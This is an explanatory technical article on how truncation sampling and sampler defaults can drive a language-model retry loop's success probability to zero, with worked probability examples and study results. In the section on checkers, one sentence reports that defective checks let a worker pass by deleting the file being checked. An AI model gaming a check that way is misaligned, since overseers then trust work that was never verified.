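# Truncated decoding and retry loops that can never succeed

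## Retry loops and the assumption that every attempt can succeed

A retry loop is a program that calls a language model, checks the response, and calls the model again whenever the response fails the check. The check may be a compiler, a data format validator, a test suite or a proof checker. Such loops are common because testing an answer is often much easier than producing one. Most language-model software picks words partly at random, so a second call with the same prompt can return a different response. If a model succeeds one time in five, at least one of twenty calls will succeed about 99% of the time.

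The usual argument that a retry loop must eventually succeed assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same positive chance of success. Under those assumptions, the loop ends with probability one, which probability theorists call almost-sure termination. Whether an attempt can succeed depends on the model, prompt, check and sampling settings. Several ordinary settings, including rules that set the probability of unlikely words to zero, can reduce the chance of success on every attempt to exactly zero, and a loop without a limit then never ends.

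Many retry loops have a limit. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a well-built loop as a worker that makes attempts, an independent gate that decides whether the work passes, and a declared budget. The budget guarantees that the loop ends, because it runs down regardless of what the model produces, but it doesn't make success more likely. When a loop stops after its tenth failure, an outside observer can't tell whether the eleventh attempt might have worked or no attempt ever could.

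### From scores to responses

A token is a unit of text in a model's vocabulary, such as a word, a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the tokens written so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Software called the sampler picks one token from this distribution, and the model repeats the process with that token added. A special end token finishes the response. An attempt is one complete call, from prompt to returned response.

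The probability of a whole response is a product with one factor for each token. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for bounding the probability that a model's response meets a requirement, write it as

μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁),

where the last token of a finished response is the end token. A single factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

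The factors come from a function called softmax. The network's last layer gives each token a score, known as a logit, which can be any real number. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

P(token j) = exp(oⱼ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ).

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 0 and −20, their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.000000002, and their probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00000000025. The third token is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero. It would still be above zero with a logit of −2,000, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a softmax model therefore gives every string of tokens some probability, including strings that could never occur in its training data. This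 is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a real machine can still produce zeros. According to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), PyTorch's single-precision exponential becomes exactly zero at an argument of about −103.3.

A response can have a positive probability that is still far too small for retries to help. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. An acceptable answer usually has many variants, and their probabilities add up, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct responses are still too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. They also attach two easily overlooked conditions to the positivity result. The softmax must be unmasked, meaning that no tokens have been removed from the distribution, and the generation rules must permit the response.

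### Success set, support and success probability

Fix a prompt and a check. The success set S contains every response that the check would accept. It depends on the check alone and takes no account of how likely any response is. The support of a sampler is the set of outputs to which it gives probability greater than zero. Write q(y) for the probability that the sampler, with all its settings in place, produces the response y. The success probability of an attempt is then

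p = Σ q(y), summed over all y in S that reach the check.

The last condition covers software that replaces or drops a response between the sampler and the check. No term in the sum is negative, so p is zero only if every acceptable response either lies outside the support or doesn't reach the check.

A response here is a sequence of tokens, and many different sequences can produce the same text. Vieira and colleagues show that even the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible encodings. If the check depends only on the text, every encoding of an acceptable answer belongs to S, and ruling out one encoding does not rule out the answer.

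Published definitions differ on which probabilities go into the sum. Wadhwa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all complete responses that satisfy the requirement, using the model's raw next-token distributions. Wu and colleagues use the distribution produced by the actual decoding protocol, including the temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities) and any truncation. Under the raw distribution, in exact arithmetic, the sum is positive whenever S contains at least one finite response, which is probably why the termination argument's premise looks harmless. But a deployed retry loop samples from the second distribution, under which S can have a total probability of zero.

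### Independent attempts with a constant p

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and independence lets the failures multiply:

P(the first n attempts all fail) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt's probability of success, p, is positive, then (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability of an endless run of failures is at most (1 − p)ⁿ for every n, so it is zero. If p is zero, (1 − p)ⁿ equals one for every n.

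The expected number of attempts comes from the same formula. The loop makes its first attempt with certainty, its second with probability 1 − p, its third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up gives

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

With p = 0 every term is one and the sum is infinite.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. In repeated attempts by the Pythia family of models at 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions, the success rates on individual problems followed the predicted curve. The independence assumption is therefore reasonable when a loop sends the same prompt each time with fresh randomness. A loop that adds the last error message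 to the prompt changes p between attempts, so it needs a different calculation.

A success probability of 0.001 is poor, and it is still a different case from zero.

| Attempts | Chance that all fail, p = 0.001 | Chance that all fail, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 100% |

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, the loop takes 1,000 attempts on average, and an operator who wants a 95% chance of success should budget for about 3,000. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the price of a call. If p = 0, every attempt will fail, however many the operator pays for. The first hundred attempts will usually look the same in both cases, because a loop with p = 0.001 has about a 90% chance of failing all of them.

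Larger samples reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Wu and colleagues sampled a small reasoning model and its base model 4,096 or 8,192 times on each question in a group of mathematics benchmarks. On 131 of 1,547 questions, neither model produced a verified success. A question with p = 0.001 would remain unsolved after 4,096 attempts less than 2% of the time, so the success probability is likely to be below 0.001 for most of the 131. The counts are not enough to tell whether it is one in a million or zero.

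A retry loop can also end because its checker accepts a wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of generate-and-check systems, gives the chance that a round ends the loop as the chance of a correct answer that the checker accepts plus the chance of a wrong answer that it accepts by mistake. If the first term is zero and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, the loop stops after 100 rounds on average, always with a wrong answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defective checks in their own catalogue of loops, in code that had already shipped and passed review. Some defects of this kind let a worker pass by deleting the file being checked.

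### The 4/δ theorem

Several published analyses of language-model systems build on the constant-p calculation. For example, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that each step of a task allows up to R attempts, which are independent and identically distributed. Its lower bound on the chance of advancing correctly contains the factor 1 − ρᴿ, where ρ is the probability that an attempt is rejected. If ρ is one, this factor is zero for every R.

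The most explicit case is the LLM-Verifier Convergence Theorem, which Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, published in December 2025. It concerns programs that use a language model together with formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The theorem divides the work into four stages:

- CodeGen, in which the model writes code or a specification;
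- Compilation, which tests the result for syntax and compilation errors;
- InvariantSynth, which looks for loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop in the code and that the proof needs;
- SMTSolving, in which an automatic solver attempts the proof.

The process has four stages, followed by a final state, Verified, which it never leaves. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ and moves the process forward. If the attempt fails, the process tries the same stage again. The theorem assumes that δ is fixed and the same at all four stages, with 0 < δ ≤ 1.

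From stage i, the chance of passing all the remaining stages without a failure is δ to the power 5 − i, which is positive because δ is. Since the chain has finitely many states, it therefore reaches Verified with probability one. Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, as calculated above, so the four together take 4/δ. The expected total is eight attempts when the stage success rate δ is 0.5, and forty when it is 0.1.

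The mean is right for the chain as defined, but two other formulas in the paper are wrong. A background section gives the expected length as (4 − 3δ)/δ, which at δ = 1 allows only one step for four stages. The theorem also bounds the chance of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is too low. For δ = 0.5, the true chance of needing more than ten attempts is 176/1,024, or about 17%, while the bound with the proof's constant is less than 1%. The correct expression has an extra factor that grows like k³. Neither error affects almost-sure arrival, but timeouts based on the printed bound will be too short.

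Dantas and colleagues then report more than 90,000 trials in which every run reached Verified. These were simulations that used no language model or verifier. For each of nine values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, a program added four random numbers drawn from a geometric distribution (the distribution of the number of attempts up to a first success). It did this 10,000 times for each value, and all the trials together used about a tenth of a second of processor time. The averages were very close to the predicted 4/δ (39.876 against 40 for δ = 0.1, and 4.443 against 4.444 for δ = 0.9).

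This agreement confirms that four geometric waiting times with mean 1/δ add up to 4/δ. It could not have shown whether δ is positive for a real model with a real sampler, because the program set δ to a positive value at the start. The paper acknowledges that tests with real models remain future work and that values of δ near zero need further analysis. Even so, its summary of practical implications states that such systems "will virtually always converge", whatever the model's capability, and the simulations do not support a claim that broad.

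The paper takes some of its evidence for realistic values of δ from other studies. It tabulates success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, including 0.543 for GPT-4 repairing vulnerable code and 0.479 for Baldur, a system that writes mathematical proofs. These rates are measured across whole benchmarks, whereas a retry loop works on one task. A model could score 0.479 by proving nearly half the theorems every time and never proving the rest.

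Real results can come close to that pattern. On a counting task in the study by Wu and colleagues, the trained model answered 28% of questions correctly in one attempt. With 1,024 attempts per question, it answered only 30% correctly at least once, although a few dozen attempts would have solved nearly all of them if each question had had a 0.28 chance of success. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, allowed eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Depending on the model and setting, between five and eight tasks had no full pass. One model passed six tasks on all eight attempts and eight tasks on none. Eight failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, since a model with a 0.2 chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about one time in six, but these results do show that an average success rate is a poor guide to any particular task.

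Averaging over stages can also hide a stage that never succeeds. Dantas and colleagues defend the constant δ as an "average effective capability". Suppose that three stages succeed with probability 0.9 and the fourth with probability zero. The average is 0.675, so 4/δ predicts completion in about six attempts, but the process clears three stages quickly and never passes the fourth.

### Where a zero can come from

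The sum that defines p has no terms, and is therefore zero, when no acceptable answer exists. A specification may contradict itself, or the task may be to prove a false statement. In the four-stage chain, this happens when code compiles but contains a bug, because no invariant will let a sound solver prove it correct and the chain has no step back from SMTSolving to CodeGen. A broken checker that rejects everything also leaves no answer that can succeed. Such a checker is hard to recognise from the failures alone because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note, a file that will not parse can look exactly the same whether the work or the checker is at fault.

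In other loops, acceptable answers exist, but the sampler gives every one of them probability zero. The model may have given them a reasonable probability before the sampling settings removed at least one necessary token from each. More retries can't help in this case, but changing the settings may be enough.

The sampler may also produce acceptable responses that something later discards, such as a filter that replaces the response with a refusal before the check. In that case, the model's probabilities and the sampler's settings would both look normal. A sampler and a filter can also bring p to zero together when neither would alone, if the sampler excludes most of the acceptable answers and the filter discards the rest.

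## Top-k, nucleus and threshold sampling: which tokens get probability zero

Many samplers remove tokens deliberately. At each step, a truncation rule picks a set of tokens to keep, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The tokens that stay available form the kept set. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write the result as

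P′(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in the kept set, and P′(x) = 0 if it is not.

Here P(x) is the model's probability for the token x, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and Z is the total probability of the kept set. Since Z is at most one, dividing by it never lowers a probability. Truncation therefore makes a response impossible if any of its tokens is removed, and otherwise leaves it at least as likely as before. The sampler chooses a new kept set at every step, so a token missing at one position may be available at the next.

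### How each rule chooses the kept set

Two of the rules below use the entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ P(x) log P(x), which measures how widely the probability is spread. The surprise of a token x is −log P(x), and H is the average surprise. The definition of min-p comes from *Generation*, a page in Hugging Face's model library documentation. Locally typical sampling comes from *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), and Hewitt and colleagues define the other rules.

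- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. It removes nothing when k equals the size of the vocabulary.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adds up probabilities from the most likely token downwards and stops as soon as the total reaches the setting. It keeps every token up to and including that point. A setting of 1 removes nothing.
- Min-p sampling multiplies the probability of the most likely token by the setting and keeps every token that is at least as likely as the product. A setting of 0 removes nothing.
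- Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability greater than a fixed number ε. It removes nothing when ε is 0.
- Eta sampling keeps every token with a probability greater than either ε or α × exp(−H), whichever is smaller. Hewitt and colleagues set α to the square root of ε, so that ε is the only setting. Again, 0 removes nothing.
- Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by the distance between their surprise and the entropy, |H + log P(x)|. It keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least the setting. A setting of 1 removes nothing.

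Eta sampling differs from epsilon sampling only when many tokens are plausible. The term exp(−H) is each token's probability in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. With ε = 0.0009 and α = 0.03, the entropy term sets the threshold once the distribution has higher entropy than a uniform one over about 33 tokens. For a uniform distribution over 10,000 tokens, it lowers the threshold to 0.000003, so every token passes.

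Epsilon sampling at 0.0009 would remove all 10,000 of those tokens, since each has a probability of 0.0001. Software then needs a fallback, and Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) write in *p-less Sampling* that it usually keeps just the most likely token or the top few. The flattest distribution can therefore produce the smallest kept set. Tan and colleagues list eta sampling among the rules with this problem, but its kept set can't be empty when α is below one, because the most likely token has a probability of at least exp(−H).

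### One step with six tokens

Suppose a model's next token can only be one of six, A to F, with probabilities 0.50, 0.22, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The table gives their probabilities after truncation and rescaling.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Top-k = 3 | 0.595 | 0.262 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.9 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0 | 0 |
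| Min-p = 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.227 | 0.124 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Locally typical, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps four tokens because the first three add up to only 0.84, and D brings the total to 0.92. The min-p threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which is exactly the probability of E. vLLM, a popular library for running models, removes only tokens below the threshold, so it keeps E. An implementation that kept only tokens above the threshold would remove E and keep four tokens. Epsilon and eta sampling with ε = 0.04 keep the same five tokens as min-p here, and with ε = 0.0009 they keep all six.

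If only F leads to success, a loop without truncation succeeds with probability p = 0.03 per attempt and needs about 33 attempts on average. Under each of the four truncation rules in the table, p is zero and the loop never succeeds. If only C leads to success, top-k = 3 raises p from 0.12 to 0.143 and cuts the average from about eight attempts to seven. A truncation setting can therefore improve a benchmark average while making some of the benchmark's tasks impossible.

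Locally typical sampling can even remove the most likely token. The six-token distribution has an entropy of about 1.39. B's surprise of 1.51 is closer to this than A's 0.69, so the rule takes B first. At a setting of 0.2, which Meister and colleagues tested for story generation, B's probability of 0.22 is enough on its own, so A's probability drops from 0.50 to zero. At a setting of 0.9, the rule keeps the same four tokens as top-p.

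The p-less rule proposed by Tan and colleagues has no settings. It keeps tokens whose probability is at least the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. In this example the sum is about 0.32, so the rule keeps only A. In tests on mathematics and reasoning questions with three models, p-less sampling usually scored higher than top-p, epsilon and eta sampling, and its performance declined less at high temperatures. But it removes at least one token unless all tokens are equally likely, and if it excludes the answer an operator needs, the operator cannot loosen it.

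### Temperature, and why the order matters

The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y)^(1/T), summed over all tokens y.

A temperature below one favours the likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature above one evens out the distribution. Any power of a positive number is positive, so in exact arithmetic no temperature above zero removes a token. (Software treats temperature zero as a special case, equivalent to top-k with k = 1.)

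*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes temperature from truncation, but does so by treating decoding as an optimisation problem. A decoding method chooses, from a set of permitted distributions, the one that maximises average score minus a penalty. If the penalty is negative entropy, the solution is the softmax, the weight on the penalty is the temperature, and every token has a positive probability. Top-k and top-p add restrictions on which tokens may have any probability.

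Temperature doesn't remove tokens itself, but applying it before a truncation rule changes the probabilities that the rule uses. In the six-token example, a temperature of 0.5 applied first would change the probabilities that top-p = 0.9 uses.

| Sampler | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 only | 0.775 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Temperature, then top-p | 0.838 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
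| Top-p, then temperature | 0.783 | 0.152 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

When temperature is applied first, A and B add up to 0.925, so top-p keeps only those two tokens. When top-p is applied first, it uses the original probabilities and keeps four tokens. If D is the only token that leads to success, the loop needs about 50 attempts on average with top-p first and can never succeed with temperature first.

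Widely used programs apply temperature at different points. vLLM applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. For llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists a default order in which temperature comes last. With the settings in the table, vLLM would therefore keep two tokens and llama.cpp four. Copying a configuration from one program to the other can change which responses are possible.

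The order also determines whether a higher temperature can restore a token. If temperature is applied before top-p = 0.9, a temperature of 2 restores E, and a temperature of 3 restores F with a probability of about 0.10. At that temperature, a loop that needs F would succeed after about ten attempts on average. If top-p is applied first, it removes F before the temperature has any effect, so no temperature can restore it.

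Top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after it, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. The order does matter for min-p. Applying a temperature T before min-p with setting m keeps the same tokens as min-p with setting m^T and no temperature. At T = 0.5, a min-p of 0.1 is as strict as a min-p of about 0.32 on the original distribution, and it keeps only A and B.

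Truncation rules can affect one another in the same way. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* warns users who combine samplers that the order changes the final distribution. Suppose top-k = 3 runs first and the software rescales the result before applying top-p = 0.8. A and B now add up to 0.857, so top-p removes C. If top-p = 0.8 runs first, it keeps A, B and C, and top-k = 3 removes nothing more.

### Why samplers truncate

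Truncation usually improves text. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to how language models are trained. When the next word in the training text is x, the model's loss is −log P(x), which grows without limit as P(x) approaches zero. Because unexpected words could cause huge losses, training leads the model to give a little probability to every word in every context, including words that make no sense there.

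They express this idea as a mixture:

P = λP* + (1 − λ)Q.

Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model's distribution as the mixture λP* + (1 − λ)Q, where P* is the true distribution of the language, Q is a smoothing distribution close to uniform, and λ is close to one. Truncation then serves as "desmoothing" by estimating which words have positive probability under P* and removing the rest. They call the mixture an idealised assumption, so it explains why truncation could work but doesn't prove that real models have this structure.

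Small amounts of noise add up over a long response. If 40,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the sampler has a 4% chance of picking one of them at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such pick is about 98%. Hewitt and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four, to demonstrate the damage this can do. They mixed a uniform distribution into the model's predictions. The generated text turned to nonsense as soon as the sampler picked a word from outside the counts, because the model had never seen the resulting sequence and could only choose the next word at random.

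A rule that removes noise can also remove reasonable words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p sampling at 0.95 therefore keeps only "is" and removes every other continuation, including "'s", "was" and "isn" (the start of "isn't"). Top-p can remove a token with a probability of up to 1 − p, here 0.05, which is high for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A retry loop that needed a response beginning "My name was" could never succeed with this setting.

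Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 keeps these alternatives, but it does badly after "The", where thousands of continuations are reasonable and most are individually unlikely. Top-p keeps more than ten thousand words there. Eta sampling is meant to handle both situations, and in a human evaluation, readers found the long documents it generated more plausible than those from top-p. Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that only keeping the whole vocabulary guarantees that every valid word is included, because the true probability of a valid word can be arbitrarily close to zero.

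A retry loop can succeed only if truncation keeps the tokens its check requires, however implausible they are. For example, a check might require a misspelt field name because an old database uses it. The misspelling may be rare in ordinary text, so even a rule that works perfectly as desmoothing could remove it.

### A theorem about thresholds

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a mathematical reason why removing unlikely tokens can work. Let P*(x) be the true probability of a token in some context and P(x) the model's estimate. They assume that the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ:

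log P*(x) − log P(x) ≤ δ for every token x.

Their theorem states that the model then never overestimates a probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). The assumption means each P(y) is at least exp(−δ) × P*(y). If P*(x) is zero, the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to one, so the model's probabilities for those tokens add up to at least exp(−δ), leaving at most 1 − exp(−δ) for x. A similar calculation covers tokens with positive true probability.

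A sampler that keeps only tokens with probabilities above a threshold of at least 1 − exp(−δ) will therefore discard every token outside the true support. The result also covers top-k and top-p, since each amounts to a threshold that varies from step to step. It doesn't cover locally typical sampling, which can remove the most likely token while keeping less likely ones.

How much this guarantees depends on δ. For a threshold of 0.0009, a typical value in epsilon sampling, δ must be about 0.0009, so the model must give every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If it gives even one token half of its true probability, the theorem requires a threshold of at least 0.5, which at most one token can exceed. Finlayson and colleagues also derive a bound on δ from the model's smallest assigned probability, but the resulting threshold is so high that no token can pass it. The theorem therefore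 shows that small errors would justify truncation, but not that real models' errors are small enough for the thresholds in use.

The theorem also guarantees only that, under its assumption, every kept token is valid. A valid token may still be discarded. Finlayson and colleagues write that thresholds "necessarily discard some tokens with nonzero true probability". If the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. A retry loop needs a guarantee that no necessary token is missing, which the theorem doesn't provide.

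One proposed rule addresses the ranking problem by using the weights of the model's last layer to work out which tokens must have a positive true probability. It can keep an unlikely token while rejecting a more likely one. In pilot experiments on open-ended text, it did better than threshold rules when both were set to be close to greedy. It still sets some tokens' probabilities to zero, so it can make a necessary token unavailable.

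### Truncation by default

Sampling can be truncated without the user choosing it. The Debian manual page for llama.cpp lists defaults of top-k = 40, top-p = 0.95, min-p = 0.05 and a temperature of 0.8. In the six-token example, top-k and min-p remove nothing at these values, but top-p stops after E, where the total reaches 0.97, so a loop that needs F would never succeed on the default settings.

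According to Hugging Face's documentation, its library decodes greedily unless the user turns on sampling. Sampling then defaults to top-k = 50 and top-p = 1, which removes all but 50 tokens at each step, unless the user or the model's own configuration file sets other values.

The configuration file, generation_config.json, comes with the model and holds its developer's recommended settings. vLLM's built-in sampling defaults remove no tokens, but its *Quickstart* explains that the server applies the model's file if there is one. vLLM does the same when a program calls it directly without specifying sampling parameters. Two vLLM installations can therefore truncate differently because they run different models.

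These files can be very restrictive. A member of the vLLM project explained on GitHub (2025) that the file for Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that works with images and text, set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. On a server that applies these defaults, each step has only one possible token, so raising the temperature makes no difference. A configuration file for another model on Hugging Face sets temperature to 0.15, top-p to 0.75, top-k to 50 and min-p to 0.06. In the six-token example, these settings keep only A if temperature is applied first and three tokens if it is applied last.

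Hosted services may pass on the same settings. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) directs customers to the model's configuration file for the defaults, and gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Modular's *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults* describes a similar mechanism in software for running models.

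The table compares several defaults. Its last column gives the number of tokens that would survive in the six-token example.

| Software and model | Truncation when the user sets nothing | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 | 5 |
| Hugging Face library, sampling on, no values in the model's file | Top-k 50 | 6 |
| vLLM, no values in the model's file | None | 6 |
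| vLLM with the file for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Top-p 0.9, after temperature 0.6 | 3 |
| vLLM with the file for Qwen2.5-VL | Top-k 1, top-p 0.001 | 1 |

Top-k sampling with k = 50 removes nothing in a six-token example, but with a real vocabulary of 50,000, it gives 99.9% of the tokens probability zero at every step. Most of those tokens would be very unlikely anyway.

Defaults also change between versions. In an earlier release, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling* told users to request the model's recommended settings explicitly, because vLLM didn't apply them otherwise. Later versions apply them automatically. A retry loop that once had a small chance of success could lose it after an upgrade, even if its prompt, model and code stay the same.

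To rule out truncation in llama.cpp or vLLM, a user has to explicitly set top-k to 0, top-p to 1 and min-p to 0. Starting the vLLM server with the option "--generation-config vllm" makes it ignore the model's recommended sampling settings. In llama.cpp, Mirostat also has to be off, which is the default. Mirostat is a truncation rule that adjusts its threshold to keep the surprise of the text near a target. When it is on, llama.cpp ignores the top-k, top-p and locally typical settings.

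## From excluded tokens to outputs that cannot be produced

A truncation rule acts on one token at a time, but a retry loop usually checks a complete response. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a response under truncation as the usual product over its tokens, using the rescaled probabilities P′ instead of the model's original ones.

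The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end token. A response with 499 near-certain tokens and one excluded token therefore has probability zero. A response is also impossible if the rule excludes the end token at the point where the response should stop.

Excluding a token at one step removes every response that begins with the text so far and continues with that token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, top-k = 50 leaves one in 10¹⁵⁰ of all 50-token sequences. Nearly all the lost sequences are gibberish, so we can't tell from this fraction whether the useful ones survive.

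Truncation makes the responses that survive it more likely. If the tokens kept at steps 1 to n of a response have total probabilities Z₁ to Zₙ, truncation divides the response's original probability by Z₁ × … × Zₙ. A rule that keeps 90% of the probability at each of 50 steps makes a surviving response about 194 times as likely. Because these totals differ between responses, truncation can also change which of two responses is more likely. Gareev and colleagues give an example with four symbols in which "ab" is more likely than "ba" before truncation and less likely afterwards.

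### A loop needs only one possible response

A retry loop doesn't need any particular response. It can succeed as long as the sampler can produce at least one member of the success set S. Leaving output filters aside, the success probability under truncation is

p′ = Σ P(y) / (Z₁ × … × Zₙ), summed over the responses y in S that contain no excluded token.

Suppose a check accepts three responses, with probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 before truncation, so that p = 0.07. A rule excludes a token from the most likely response and keeps 90% of the probability at every step of the other two. If those two are five tokens long, the success probability after truncation, p′, is 0.03 / 0.9⁵, or about 0.051. If they are ten tokens long, p′ is about 0.086. The success probability can therefore fall or rise when truncation removes the most likely accepted response. It becomes zero only if the rule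 excludes at least one token from each of the three.

The check determines how many responses a truncation rule would have to eliminate before retries could never succeed. A program that compares the output with a stored string may accept only one text. A test suite accepts any program that passes, whatever its variable names and comments, and a proof checker accepts every valid proof of the statement. A sampler that can't produce the reference solution to a programming task may still be able to produce thousands of other solutions that pass.

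However, the alternatives may all need the same text, such as the name of a function that the tests call. If that name is unusual, truncation could block every acceptable program. But a different opening may make the name likely enough to keep, because the set of kept tokens depends on everything written so far.

### One text, many token sequences

When a check reads only text, truncation makes an answer impossible only if it excludes at least one token from every token sequence that spells the answer. Llama 2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model could also write it as "Tok", "en" and "s". In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 tokenizations of this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract.

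In practice, alternative tokenizations probably let the model produce few texts that truncation would otherwise rule out. The tokenizer's own division of a text, called the canonical tokenization, usually has nearly all of the text's probability. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the total probability over all tokenizations for a range of models and datasets. Ignoring the alternatives changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, although the difference was larger for text with long, complex words. A rule that removes a canonical token for being unlikely will often also remove the even less likely tokens in the alternatives.

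The string "Hypnopaturist" is one exception. Geh and colleagues found that its canonical sequence, "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist", had only 0.04% of the string's probability, while "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" had 99.48%. A truncation rule could exclude the canonical sequence and the model could still easily produce the text. The researchers also found that models write more non-canonical sequences as their output gets longer, and that a large portion of these are in code or in languages that use Unicode characters. Many retry loops are used to generate code, so the exceptions may matter more for them than the averages for English suggest.

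Checking every tokenization of a long text is impractical. Geh and colleagues prove that finding the most likely one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. They also prove that adding up the probabilities of all of them is even harder. However, if a text's canonical tokenization contains no excluded token, the text can be produced.

### How often truncation excludes words that people wrote

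*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often common truncation settings exclude tokens that human writers chose. The study took 5,261 English texts (1,947 passages of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports) and scored them with five open models: GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B.

The method was teacher-forced scoring, in which the model receives a known text and computes, at each position, the probability of the token the writer used next. The exclusion rate is the share of those tokens that fall outside the kept set. Garcés Arias and colleagues computed this rate separately for each of the five models, using that model's own tokenizer, and averaged the results.

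| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-k = 100 | 5.4% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Top-p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Top-p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Top-p = 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Top-k = 50, which Hugging Face's library uses by default when sampling is on, excluded about one in twelve of the writers' tokens. Writers mostly chose tokens that the models ranked near the top, with a median rank between 1 and 2. But the mean rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text, because a few tokens ranked very low. Between 4% and 7% of tokens ranked below 100th.

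A separate analysis with the same five models covered epsilon and eta sampling, which set a minimum probability for each token. Its top-p rates are slightly higher than those in the first table because the set-up differed.

| Rule | Exclusion rate | Average size of kept set |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 tokens |
| Top-p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 tokens |
| Locally typical, 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 tokens |
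| Epsilon = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 tokens |
| Epsilon = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 tokens |
| Eta, ε = 0.002 | 6.8% | 66 tokens |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 tokens |

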